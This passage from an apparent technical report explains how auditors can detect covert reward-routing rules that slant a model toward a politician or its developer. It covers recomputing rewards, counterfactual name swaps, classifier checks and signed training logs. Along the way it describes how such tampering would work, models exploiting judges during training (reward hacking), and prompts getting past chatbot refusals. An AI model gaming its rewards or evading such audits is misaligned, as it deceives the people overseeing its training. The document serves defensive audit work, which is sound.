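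Like other broad averages, neither score would reliably reveal a change limited to one subject. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic, so a model that went from passing every pair on one topic to failing all nine would lose only 0.67 percentage points overall. Publishing the scores for each topic would help, although nine pairs is a small sample. Both tests also concentrate on issues rather than individual politicians.

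OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses in that traffic have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate could be correct even if every answer about one senator were slanted. OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation, so a test of this kind would not cover behaviour like Grok 4's.

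Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports even-handedness of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and persuasive arguments. Neither model had a system prompt in this test, so a system prompt can't explain the difference. The improvement could have come from new training data, different human ratings or a changed reward, and the score doesn't show which.

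Scores can also move without any change to the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 earlier in 2026, it adjusted how its software graded answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. An auditor comparing a model with its predecessor should therefore run both through the same version of the test.

### Whether the developers reward even-handedness

Anthropic says in a 2025 post that it uses "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards responses that come closer to a set of written traits. The company has included traits about political fairness since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to give information or discuss different perspectives, without taking sides, on subjects such as abortion, gun control, political parties and immigration.

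The last trait is a disclosed example of a reward that depends on the subject. The condition is in the wording of the trait, so a reviewer might find no code that handles political prompts separately. Anthropic does not say how much weight these traits have relative to other rewards, or which training prompts it uses them on. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the trait has the same weight for every politician.

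OpenAI is less specific. It built its evaluation to "test and train" its models and wants to use it for "targeted behavioral fixes", but the post doesn't mention a reward for even-handedness. The fixes might involve a reward, new example answers or a different system prompt. If OpenAI used the same grader as a reward, the model could learn forms of bias that the grader misses, and a good score on the test would be weaker evidence of even-handedness.

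### What outside tests have found

Independent tests often find larger slants, partly because they measure something different. *The Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots in 2026 and counted how many answers presented arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
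|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek, China) | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A model's slant is therefore poor evidence of what its developer intended.

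When asked about American issues, the Chinese model DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, as GPT-5.5 did. One plausible reason is that both learned from much of the same English text. The test did not cover slant or refusals on Chinese politics, which could have quite different causes. For instance, a filter on a company's website might block answers that the model itself would give. An auditor can check for this by running the model without the website, if the model is available to download.

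The Decoder draws a stronger conclusion about Grok, which took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's public view. The article treats this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened. That is possible, but Grok 4.3 could also have found Musk's posts through a search or learned the position from text on X. The article suggests training data as a likely reason for Grok's left-leaning answers, so it explains the two slants differently even though the evidence for both is the same kind of behaviour.

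A study of elections in autumn 2026 found almost the opposite for Grok. The research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The models were newer and the question was of a different kind, so these results don't contradict the *Post*'s.

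Convovo used the models' developer APIs. The consumer apps at first declined to recommend anyone, and OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect what ordinary users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced mostly the same choices. Auditors can use the apps to check what reaches the public and the APIs to see more of what the model has learned.

The models also searched for different things. GPT-6.1 Sol looked more often for positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok 4.7 for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. These searches explain part of how each model reached its choice, but not why the models searched differently. Parikh also repeated 30 races with web search switched off. This test separates a model's own leanings from the influence of the pages it finds, but can't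 show which part of training produced those leanings.

The best-identified cause in these studies is ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which is separate from training. In Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions in their own accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which setting had produced it.

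Repeating the questions mattered because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The results are preliminary, but memory is the likely cause because the user, account and question stayed the same.

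An auditor should therefore switch memory off before testing for a slant. An effect this small is also hard to detect. An auditor would need about 1,600 independent answers from each of two versions of a model to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five at the usual 5% significance threshold. If a changed reward weight shifted answers about one senator by that amount, hardly anyone would ask enough questions to notice.

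### Favouring the developer

There is less evidence on company bias. Anthropic's 2026 system card includes a measure of "self-serving bias", meaning unprompted favouritism towards the model itself or its developer. An automated auditor looks for it in about 4,100 investigations of each model, and the published score is the average. Only a few of these investigations may concern the company's products, so favouritism towards those products might barely change the average.

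Anthropic also tests whether Claude grades its own work too leniently. The model scores transcripts of bad behaviour, such as misleading a user, once when told that Claude produced the transcript and once when told that a rival's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10. The transcript is identical both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of the name well. However, it measures favouritism towards Claude as an author, not towards Anthropic's products.

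Even a bias this small could matter if the model were used to judge responses during training. Group-relative training cancels out a bonus that every response to a prompt receives equally, but a bonus for praising the company would still affect training because some responses would praise it more than others.

In the Convovo study, ChatGPT often drew on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content partnerships with OpenAI. Grok cited X, Musk's social network, in 41% of its answers. Business ties might explain these choices, but so might convenience, since the Associated Press and Axios are obvious sources for election news and X is presumably easy for xAI to search.

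A better test would ask several companies' models to rate the same products. Suppose company A's model gives A's product 8 out of 10 and B's product 7, while B's model gives both 7.5. A's model favours A's product by one point more than B's model does. This comparison removes any advantage that appears in both models' ratings, such as one product being better. It doesn't show which model is biased, so the auditor would also want ratings from other companies' models. It also doesn't show the cause of the extra point, which could be a system prompt that describes the product, documentation in the training data, or a reward for knowing who built the model, like the one Reflection used for Beam.

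### From a slant to its cause

Ordinary training produces many biases that nobody chose. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 500 politicians, and the model noticeably favours 26 of them, 25 for ordinary reasons and one because of an insider. Even if the test identifies all 26, a name picked at random from that list has only about a 4% chance of being the insider's. The auditor could look first at politicians with ties to company staff, but the model would favour some of those for ordinary reasons too.

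Auditors can rule out some causes from outside the company. For others they need internal records:

| Possible cause | What an outsider can do | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ask the same questions without it | The prompt's edit history |
| Search or memory | Switch it off | The queries, pages and memories used |
| Output filter | Run a downloadable model separately | The filter's log |
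| Pretraining text | Test the model from before post-training, if the developer released it | The documents and how often training used them |
| Human ratings | Little | The ratings and the raters' instructions |
| Reward rule | Little | The rule as it ran, with the scores for each response |

If a slant remains when the model runs without its system prompt, search, memory and filters, it probably comes from training. Causes within training can combine. For example, a model might learn a mild preference for a senator from news articles, and an ordinary reward for lively writing might then strengthen it. No single record would then show anything wrong.

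The goblins are the only deployed case described so far with a publicly confirmed link to a reward, and OpenAI needed its own training records to establish that link.

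## How auditors can find and test routing rules

An auditor who can see the training records is in a much better position than an outsider, who can query only the finished model. The auditor starts with the developer's description of the reward, because the later checks compare the code, logs or scores with it. Researchers have tried versions of the counterfactual checks below on real reward models, but they were looking for ordinary bias, not tampering. The other checks apply routine accounting and statistics, and there is no known published trial of them against a planted reward rule. All the checks assume that the records are genuine, an assumption the next section examines.

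### What the developer should declare

The declaration should cover the whole path from a prompt and its metadata to the final number:

c = ρ(x, m, y, t)

R = F_c(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Here ρ is the routing rule, x is the prompt, m is its metadata (such as the source label), y is the response and t is the training step. F_c is the formula that combines the component scores on route c. The rule depends on y because some pipelines, including Llama 2's, choose the scorer partly by what the model wrote, and on t because developers change rules during a run.

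A table of weights is a full description only if every F_c is a weighted sum, and many aren't. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes instruction-following tasks in which a response earns the reward only if it passes a Python program that checks the constraint and a judge finds that it answered the request. Reflection needed the judge because models trained on the program alone bypassed the underlying task. No pair of weights can reproduce this rule, since passing either test alone earns nothing.

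The scorer can also differ between datasets while its weight stays the same. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a method for making a reward model depend less on features such as the length or confidence of a response. For each new dataset, the method selects which of these dependencies to reduce and edits the reward model without retraining it. This is a sensible repair, but versions of the reward model edited for different datasets could rank the same responses differently, even with the same weight.

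Old rules matter too, because a rule can influence the released model even if the final run didn't use it. Reflection first scored answers to factual questions on five levels, partly by how confident they sounded. The model learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording, so Reflection cut the levels to three and tightened the judge's instructions. But it also used an earlier checkpoint, already trained on this kind of question, to write examples that a later model imitated.

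An adequate declaration would contain at least the following:

| What to declare | What an auditor could otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| Every route's condition, purpose and approver | A route for one senator |
| Every route's formula, weights, penalties and β | Scores that the program multiplies, or a threshold |
| Each scorer's version, edits and full instructions | A sentence in a judge's instructions about one subject |
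| Each route's share of prompts, before and after filtering | Prompts that the training program discarded |
| Classifier versions and thresholds | A new version that sends different prompts to a route |
| Defaults and error handling | The reward for an unknown label or a failed judge |
| Overrides | A setting that outranks the file a reviewer read |
| Normalisation | A change in effective weights |
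| Later training stages | A second routing rule after the reward stage |
| Dated change history | A rule that applied for only part of the run |

Two of these entries are easy to forget. Beam's training program discards groups of responses whose rewards are too uniform for the model to learn from, so a route's share of the training can differ from its share of the dataset. And when Reflection merged its two teacher models, it used a routing rule with no reward weights, which set the probability that each teacher would supervise a response in each family of tasks.

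A declaration is most useful as a program that takes a training record and returns the reward. Prose leaves gaps, such as whether a score of exactly 0.15 counts as below the threshold, and an auditor can't run it on millions of records.

A declaration shows auditors any special treatment the developer is willing to disclose, and it makes a named person answerable for the description. That person may still omit special treatment, on purpose or because they don't know about it.

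### Tracing the code

A company may not know which text reaches its reward function, and in that case it can't declare the function accurately. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recounts several accidents in which Anthropic's training exposed models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) to the systems that scored them. In the most recent one, a technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the chains of thought, twenty times the senator route's share of prompts. The error affected three models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos, and went unnoticed for a long time. Nobody has suggested that an insider was responsible.

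An auditor should trace the code backwards from the number that the training program uses to update the model. At each step, the auditor should list every input that could carry information about the subject of a prompt, including the prompt's text, the source label, category tags, the recorded correct answer and any free-form fields.

In verl, much of this path can lie outside the scoring function. When verl loads a custom function, it prints the function's name and location to the log, where an auditor can compare them with the declaration. The configuration can also supply extra arguments to the function, and these override any values from the training record that have the same name. For instance, an argument called `data_source` would replace every record's own source label before the function ran. An auditor who read only the code that calls the function would misjudge which value it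 receives.

Auditors also need to trace scoring failures. The reward manager in verl has an optional time limit for scoring a response, after which the response gets 0 and training continues. This prevents one strange response from blocking the run, but if responses on some subject regularly exceed the limit, they will get zeros that the reward weights didn't cause. The manager prints a message with the source label at each timeout, so an auditor can count them by label.

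A timeout can also misalign the logs, because the manager keeps component scores in plain lists and adds nothing for a response that timed out. Later scores in the batch then no longer line up with their responses. If the scoring function fails with some other error, verl prints the error, tries again and keeps no component scores for the whole batch. An auditor should check that each list is as long as its batch, and ask why any batch has no component scores.

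Auditors also need to trace the labels back to dataset preparation, where somebody assigned them. They can compare the dataset before and after each preparation step to list the prompts whose label, category or correct answer changed. Most changes will have ordinary explanations, such as merging two datasets. If a change moved a few hundred questions about one person to a different label, auditors should talk to whoever made it.

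When a scorer runs on someone else's computer, the auditor can learn how it behaves only by running experiments. The auditor should record the scorer's address, its version if the operator gives one, and the saved requests and replies.

Auditors can trace the code to find undeclared conditions, overrides and relabelled prompts. Tracing doesn't reveal preferences that a reward model has learned, or show whether the code in the repository is the code that ran.

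### Recomputing the rewards

If the routing rule is declared in runnable form and the logs are complete, an auditor can apply the rule to every record and compare the result with the logged reward. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces about 4.1 million responses. If the logs contain the component scores, recomputing the totals is simple arithmetic, so the auditor has no reason to check only a sample.

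In the senator example, the declared weights give the balanced response 0.77, but the log has 0.73. They give the slanted response 0.70, and the log has 0.80. The general formula for the mismatch is

logged − declared = 0.2 × (helpfulness − even-handedness)

because the altered route moved a weight of 0.2 from one component to the other. A response with equal scores on both components would show no mismatch at all. An auditor who looks at one response per prompt could miss the change, while eight responses to the same question will nearly always include one that reveals it.

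Some tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. A common 16-bit format can shift a reward of 0.77 by up to 0.002. A tolerance of 0.005 would allow for that and still flag both responses in the example.

The auditor should recompute the advantage, the normalised number that drives the update, as well as the reward. A program could calculate every reward correctly and then normalise one dataset separately, which changes how strongly the model learns from it. The auditor should also recompute which groups the program discarded and count them by route.

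Recomputation catches any departure from the declared formula, however few prompts it affects, and the auditor doesn't have to guess a name. It can't detect a slant in the declared rule itself. It also takes the component scores as given, so it doesn't detect dishonest scoring by a judge.

### Estimating weights from the logs

If the developer can't supply an executable declaration, or the auditor doesn't want to rely on one, the auditor can estimate the weights with linear regression, provided the logs hold the component scores and the total. The regression finds the weights that best predict the total from the component scores. The estimates depend heavily on which records the auditor includes.

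Suppose an auditor pools all the records from the senator example, and each component's scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pooled fit gives weights of about 0.5008, 0.3 and 0.1992 and explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the total reward. This would seem to confirm that one set of weights applies everywhere.

A separate fit for each route gives a different answer:

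| Records in the fit | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5008 | 0.3 | 0.1992 |
| Normal route | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Senator route | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The pooled fit misses the logged reward by around 0.0002 on ordinary prompts and by around 0.06 on prompts on the senator route. An auditor should therefore list the largest errors and read the prompts they came from, however good the overall fit is. This works well if the senator route is the only exception. With a dozen legitimate routes in the pool, large errors appear everywhere and those from the senator route no longer stand out.

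If the senator's questions have no route or label of their own in the logs, the auditor has to find the right way to split the records. Suppose these questions make up 8% of the prompts under a general "politics" label, and a fit for that label puts the weight on even-handedness at about 0.184 instead of the intended 0.2. That gap is enough reason to split the label further by the people and organisations named in the prompts. The auditor could also train a simple classifier that uses the records' labels, dates and wording to predict which ones have large fitting errors. If the best predictor is one surname, the auditor has found the right split.

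Regression works only if the scores vary enough. The two responses in the example are too few to determine three weights, and because their accuracy scores are the same, they reveal nothing about the weight on accuracy. If helpfulness and even-handedness always rise and fall together, no number of responses will separate their weights. The method also fails on rules that aren't sums, such as Beam's multiplied scores, unless the auditor fits a formula of the same form as the rule.

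If component scores are missing, the auditor can run the judges again, but a judge's score varies from run to run, and this noise makes the weights look smaller than they are. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 0.2 will look like 0.16. The auditor should therefore compare the estimates with those for similar routes, which the noise also shrinks, rather than with the declared weights.

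### Changing one input at a time

Recomputation and regression rely on existing records, while a counterfactual test creates new ones by changing a single input and scoring the result. Auditors can therefore use it to test a scorer whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

The simplest version changes only the metadata. The auditor runs the reward code on the same prompt and response with each source label in turn. In the example, the balanced response scores 0.77 under the normal route's label and 0.73 under the senator's. Any difference beyond rounding that the declaration doesn't predict is a finding. With 1,000 records and 100 labels, the test takes 100,000 scoring calls. The auditor can repeat it for every metadata field to learn which ones affect the reward, including any that nobody mentioned.

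Swapping one politician or company for another in a prompt gives results that are harder to interpret, because some differences are legitimate. An accurate statement about one senator's voting record may be false about another's, and its accuracy score should then fall. Testing the routing and the scoring separately helps. The auditor can give the routing rule the swapped prompt and check the route and weights it returns. These should be identical for two sitting senators unless the declaration gives a reason for a difference, so the auditor needs to allow a tolerance only when comparing scores.

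Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured how large such differences are in an ordinary published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male, on tasks where this should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept the ones that would read the same in either case, and scored each of these under both prompts.

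The identical response scored higher under the white version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%. The average advantage was about 0.24 on the reward model's scale in both cases. As far as anyone knows, no one tampered with this model. An auditor who demanded equal scores would flag it and probably most other reward models.

Much of that difference has no effect in group-relative training. Demir and colleagues separated it into two parts. One is a constant preference of about 0.24 for white and male prompts, which cancels out within each group of responses to the same prompt. The other is a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender that each response gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. This bonus doesn't cancel, so it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race or gender.

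For political prompts, the auditor should therefore compare the gap between two responses, and not the score of one. The example gives:

| | Question about the senator | Same question about a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Slanted response | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Slanted minus balanced | +0.07 | −0.07 |

The gap differs by 0.14 between the two columns and changes sign. If a reward model added 0.04 to every response about the senator, the balanced response would score 0.77 in both columns and look fair, but the gap would still differ by 0.14.

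An auditor can set the tolerance by running the same test on comparable people, such as all 100 members of the US Senate, and measuring how much the gap normally varies. If the standard deviation is 0.03, a difference of 0.14 is far outside the usual range. If the normal variation follows a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about one senator in every four such audits. This method finds a senator who is treated differently from the rest, but it misses a bias that covers half the Senate, so the auditor should also compare the averages for each party.

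Not every question suits the test. Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 pairs into three classes, which auditors could adopt:

| Class | Pairs | A political equivalent | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute should not matter | 1,737 | Summarise this speech by the senator | Small |
| The attribute changes the correct answer | 379 | Which committees does the senator chair? | Test the routing only |
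| Either approach is reasonable | 466 | Write a birthday toast for the senator | Wide |

Questions about the developer's own model mostly belong in the middle row, since "Who made you?" has a different correct answer for each company. The auditor should assign the classes before seeing any scores, to avoid the temptation to label an awkward difference legitimate afterwards.

Swapping words is also imprecise. The program that Demir and colleagues used to adapt responses exchanges a fixed list of words. It has exceptions for phrases such as "Black Friday", but it doesn't change personal names or indirect clues, and it alters words that refer to other people in the text. A question about a senator might also mention a home state, a party and a famous bill. Changing only the surname would make the question inconsistent, and a classifier may still assign it to the original senator. A language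 model can rewrite the whole question, but it may change other things as well. One remedy is to rewrite the text twice, from the senator to a colleague and back again, and compare the two rewritten versions, since both contain the model's writing habits.

An auditor may also want to know why a scorer prefers one response, and the obvious explanation is often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of reward-model scores by editing the responses. If the explanation is that concrete examples raise the score, adding examples to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring one should lower it. Explanations written by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35–38% of the time. Those from smaller models trained on the results of such edits passed 38–48% of the time.

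The same two-way edit works for political slant. The auditor makes the balanced response one-sided, makes the one-sided response balanced, and scores both again. Under the normal weights, the first edit should lower the reward and the second should raise it. The senator route reverses both results. More than half of the plausible explanations in He and colleagues' tests failed, so an auditor shouldn't accuse anyone based on an explanation nobody has tested this way.

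### How many records to check

Auditors can't run every check on every record. People can read only so many responses, and rerunning a large judge on four million of them may cost more than the rest of the audit. These checks need a sample, and a random sample is a poor choice for small routes because it may include few of their records.

If a share p of records is affected, the chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one of them is

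1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The senator route affects 0.4% of records, so a sample of 100 has only a 33% chance of including an affected record. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 748. If a sample of 100 contains no affected records, an auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only changes that affect more than about 3% of records.

An auditor may not recognise a pattern from one affected record. The auditor needs about 3,900 records for a 95% chance of including at least ten affected ones. Each record must come from a separate prompt, because eight responses to one question about a tax bill reveal nothing about how the program treats the senator.

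Sampling by route is far more efficient than sampling from all records together. With 50 routes, taking 20 random records from each gives a sample of 1,000 that covers every route, however small. If an undeclared condition affects half of a route's prompts, five records from that route have a 97% chance of including an affected prompt. If it affects a tenth of them, 29 records have a 95% chance.

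This covers only the routes that the auditor knows about. The auditor should also sample by sensitive topic, searching all the prompts for people and organisations that someone might want to favour, such as the developer, its owners, its main rivals and leading politicians. Thirty prompts on each of 25 names come to 750 records, almost exactly the size of the random sample above. This method doesn't help with names that nobody thought to list, so a modest random sample is still worth adding.

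### Checking the classifier

A routing rule with unobjectionable weights can still treat two subjects differently if its classifier routes them differently. Suppose a route for contested political questions raises the weight on even-handedness from 0.2 to 0.4, and the classifier recognises 95% of such questions about one party's politicians but only 60% of those about the other's. The average weight on even-handedness is then 0.39 for the first party and 0.32 for the second, even though every reward matches the declared formula and the table of weights contains no reference to party.

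Auditors can first rerun the recorded version of the classifier on every prompt and compare the results with the logged routes. Mismatches may come from a manual override, a different classifier version or an edited tag. This check takes little compute because classifiers are usually small and the training prompts repeat.

Next, the auditor reads a sample from each route and counts the prompts that don't belong there. If a route is small, the auditor should read all of its prompts. One person could read the senator route's 160 distinct prompts in an afternoon and check whether they match the route's stated purpose.

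Prompts that the classifier missed are harder to count because they are scattered among all the others. If 0.4% of prompts concern the senator and the classifier misses one in twenty of them, a random sample of 5,000 prompts from the other routes would contain about one. Auditors can instead estimate the number missed by using a second search method. For example, if the route holds 1,900 prompts about the senator, a keyword search of the whole dataset finds 1,800, and 1,710 appear in both, then the total is about 1,900 × 1,800 / 1,710, or 2,000, and the route is missing about 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, and the estimate will be too low if both miss the same prompts, such as those that use a nickname.

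Finally, the auditor swaps names in matched questions and checks whether the classifier's answer changes, which would directly expose the gap between the two parties. The auditor also needs to test hostile and friendly versions of each question, because a classifier might label attacks on a politician as political but praise as small talk.

A classifier audit detects uneven routing and routes whose contents don't fit their purpose. But if the developer didn't keep the old version of the classifier, the auditor can test only its replacement.

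### When there are hundreds of routes

A large developer might have hundreds of routes, too many for an auditor to study each one closely, but most of the work doesn't require that. Recomputation, label changes and name swaps run automatically, and the compute they need depends more on the number of records than on the number of rules.

People then need to read only a selection of the routes. They should start with routes that name a person or organisation, have no recorded approver, were added late in the run, or have weights that differ most from those of similar routes. Many routes will share a formula. If 80 programming datasets all use the same tests and weights, the auditor can check the formula once and confirm automatically that all 80 routes use it.

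False alarms are a problem for statistical checks. With 300 routes and three weights each, an auditor estimates 900 weights. If noisy judges supplied the component scores, about 45 of those weights will look wrong at the usual 5% threshold even if every weight is correct. Requiring a difference of about four standard errors cuts the chance of even one false alarm to roughly 5%, but it also misses smaller changes. Recomputing from complete logs avoids the problem because it estimates nothing, which is another reason to log the component scores.

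Beam's written criteria are the hardest to audit because each prompt has its own set, and so in effect its own route. An auditor can search the criteria for names and compare the criteria for matched prompts, but would probably still miss some slanted ones.

### When the component scores are wrong

Someone could leave the weights alone and change the judge's instructions, so that a slanted response about the senator scores 0.9 for even-handedness when it deserves 0.3. Under the normal weights, the slanted response would then total 0.82 and beat the balanced response's 0.77. Comparing totals with the declared rule would not reveal the change, because every total would match. Regression by route would also miss it, because it would give exactly the declared weights.

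The auditor has to check the component scores themselves. The first step is to read the judge's full instructions. The auditor can then rescore a sample with a different judge or human raters, and apply the name swaps to each component separately.

A single disagreement between two judges about one response is very weak evidence, because judges also disagree for innocent reasons. Demir and colleagues gave three judges the same detailed instructions, and all three gave the same score in 65–81% of cases, depending on the type of question. But most scores were near the top of the scale, where judges often agree by chance. Their agreement averaged only 0.26 to 0.39 on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

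The average difference between two judges' scores is more useful than the difference on a single response. If their scores typically differ by 0.2 on one response, the average difference over 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.02. A shift of 0.1 in that average on questions about one senator, with no such shift for the senator's colleagues, would be clear evidence that the first judge treats questions about that senator differently.

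The second judge should come from another developer's family of models, because related models may share blind spots. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) uses this idea: a second model reads the first judge's reasoning and makes the final decision, without being warned that bias may be present. For an audit, it seems safer to have the second judge score the response before it sees the first judge's reasoning, which might influence its score.

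The auditor must also reproduce the conditions of the original scoring. Beam's helpfulness judge, for example, compared the model's response with a fixed one in the same order throughout each group, so any preference for the response shown first cancelled out. If an auditor shuffles the order, the new scores will differ from the logged ones because of the order alone.

A component can be skewed without anyone having interfered with it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as new ones with answer order and the styles of particular models. A reward model biased towards long answers will favour whichever politician the training data discusses at greatest length. An auditor can show that a component treats one senator differently, but the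 change history is more likely to show why.

### When nobody can read the rule

Learned gates and selectors have no table of routing rules that a developer could declare. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes BayesianRouter, a selector whose choices are especially hard to reproduce. It converts the prompt and two candidate responses into a list of numbers, then draws a random estimate of how well each available reward model would compare the responses. The reward model with the highest estimate makes the comparison, and the result changes the estimates for later prompts. BayesianRouter also makes many more choices than LASER, an earlier method that picked one reward model for each batch of prompts.

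To repeat a choice exactly, an auditor needs the selector's internal state at that moment and the random numbers it drew, both of which developers could save. But repeating the choice would show only that the selector worked as designed, and the design contains nothing about senators.

The auditor can still study the selector's choices without looking inside it. If the logs record which reward model judged each pair, the auditor can compare the choices for questions about one senator with those for questions about similar senators. Suppose the selector normally picks one lenient reward model 20% of the time, but 40% of the time for questions about this senator. About 80 choices for each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Name swaps work too, but the auditor has to repeat each swap many times because the choice is partly random. A learned gate that always gives the same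 prompt the same weights is easier to test, since one run per prompt is enough.

A developer could also replace the selector with a written table. Loye and colleagues did this with their per-prompt weights and saw no clear drop in performance. But the change will sometimes reduce performance. Wu and Lu report that their selector beat any single reward model, as well as combinations of several, on tests of conversation and reasoning.

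Another approach ignores the rule and measures what it rewards. Reflection's researchers found that they could predict how common a behaviour would become from a few dozen scored groups at the start of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the formula

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π), and κη is a constant for the training set-up. The important term is g, the number of standard deviations by which responses with the behaviour outscore the others in their group. A positive g makes the behaviour spread and a negative one suppresses it. With the constant fitted on a single run, a related formula predicted how much each reward component would rise across 318 runs. The correlation with the real gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method.

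Reflection used this method to remove annoying habits, such as unnecessary formatting, not to look for tampering. An auditor could use it by marking which responses about each senator are slanted and in which direction, then calculating g for each senator. In the version of the example where accuracy also varies, g is about +1 for slanted answers about the targeted senator and −1 for slanted answers about everyone else. The method works whether the cause is a weight, a judge's instructions, a misrouted prompt or a learned gate, because all of them act through the scores. The auditor needs enough slanted responses to measure and has to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for.

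## How to show that the audited rules trained the model

An auditor might check a clean copy of the reward code while a different copy trained the model, or recompute logged rewards that the training program never used. The auditor therefore needs evidence that connects the approved rules with the program that ran, that program with the logged rewards, those rewards with the changes in the model's parameters, and those changes with the model the public uses. Researchers have proposed ways to check each connection, but mostly for simpler kinds of training than reinforcement learning.

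### What a tamper-proof record has to include

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, describes three levels of protection against an attacker who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Under Plan A, the strongest, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, stops anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, and audits the trained model. Plan B drops the data tracking, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C now, but thinks they will more likely than not reach Plan A before such attacks could become catastrophic, because more capable AI could speed up the engineering.

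Plan A targets poisoned data, but a changed reward rule can leave the data looking ordinary. Even if "training data" includes the rewards, which the training program also uses, a list of rewards doesn't show whether the approved rule produced them. For this threat, the record must also cover the reward code, the routing tables, the version of every classifier and judge, the judges' instructions, and each response's scores, total reward and advantage.

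Evidence that the audited rules trained the model should also cover changes to the data before training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every modification, filter and transformation that staff apply to a dataset. Such a log would show any changed source labels.

### From approval to a signed log

Most software teams keep their code in a version control system, which stores each change with its author and date. The developer can set the system to reject any change to reward code, routing tables or judge instructions until a second person approves it. That person should work outside the training team, because a manager can put pressure on a subordinate. If one employee's AI agents both write and review a change, only one person has approved it. The developer should also log every bypass of the review, since someone got around xAI's review of prompt changes.

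Approval covers the files in the repository, but somebody could start a run from an edited copy. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under a limited budget, includes a checklist describing a training program that records the exact version of the code and a "dirty flag", which shows whether the copy had changes that weren't saved to the repository. If the flag is set for a final training run, the auditor should ask for the missing changes.

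The program also records a hash of the configuration, which is a short string calculated from the file. Changing one weight from 0.2 to 0 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash. Before training starts, the program should hash its final settings (after all overrides), the reward code, the dataset with its source labels, the classifiers and the judges. It should then sign the list of hashes with a private key that no member of the training team can use alone. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the developer changes a rule during the run, the program signs a new list that includes the step at which the change took effect.

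During the run, the program adds a record for each response. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends storing everything the model wrote, the reward from each component and the reason for it. Developers can then rescore old responses after changing a reward, without running the model again, and an auditor can use the same records.

Logging on this scale is practical. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports reviews of its training logs every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. The reviews were meant to find broken environments and cheating by the model, but the logs also included the rewards. The run in the previous section's example produced 4.1 million responses. At 10 kilobytes each, they would take up 41 gigabytes.

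To make later edits visible, the program can link the records in a chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

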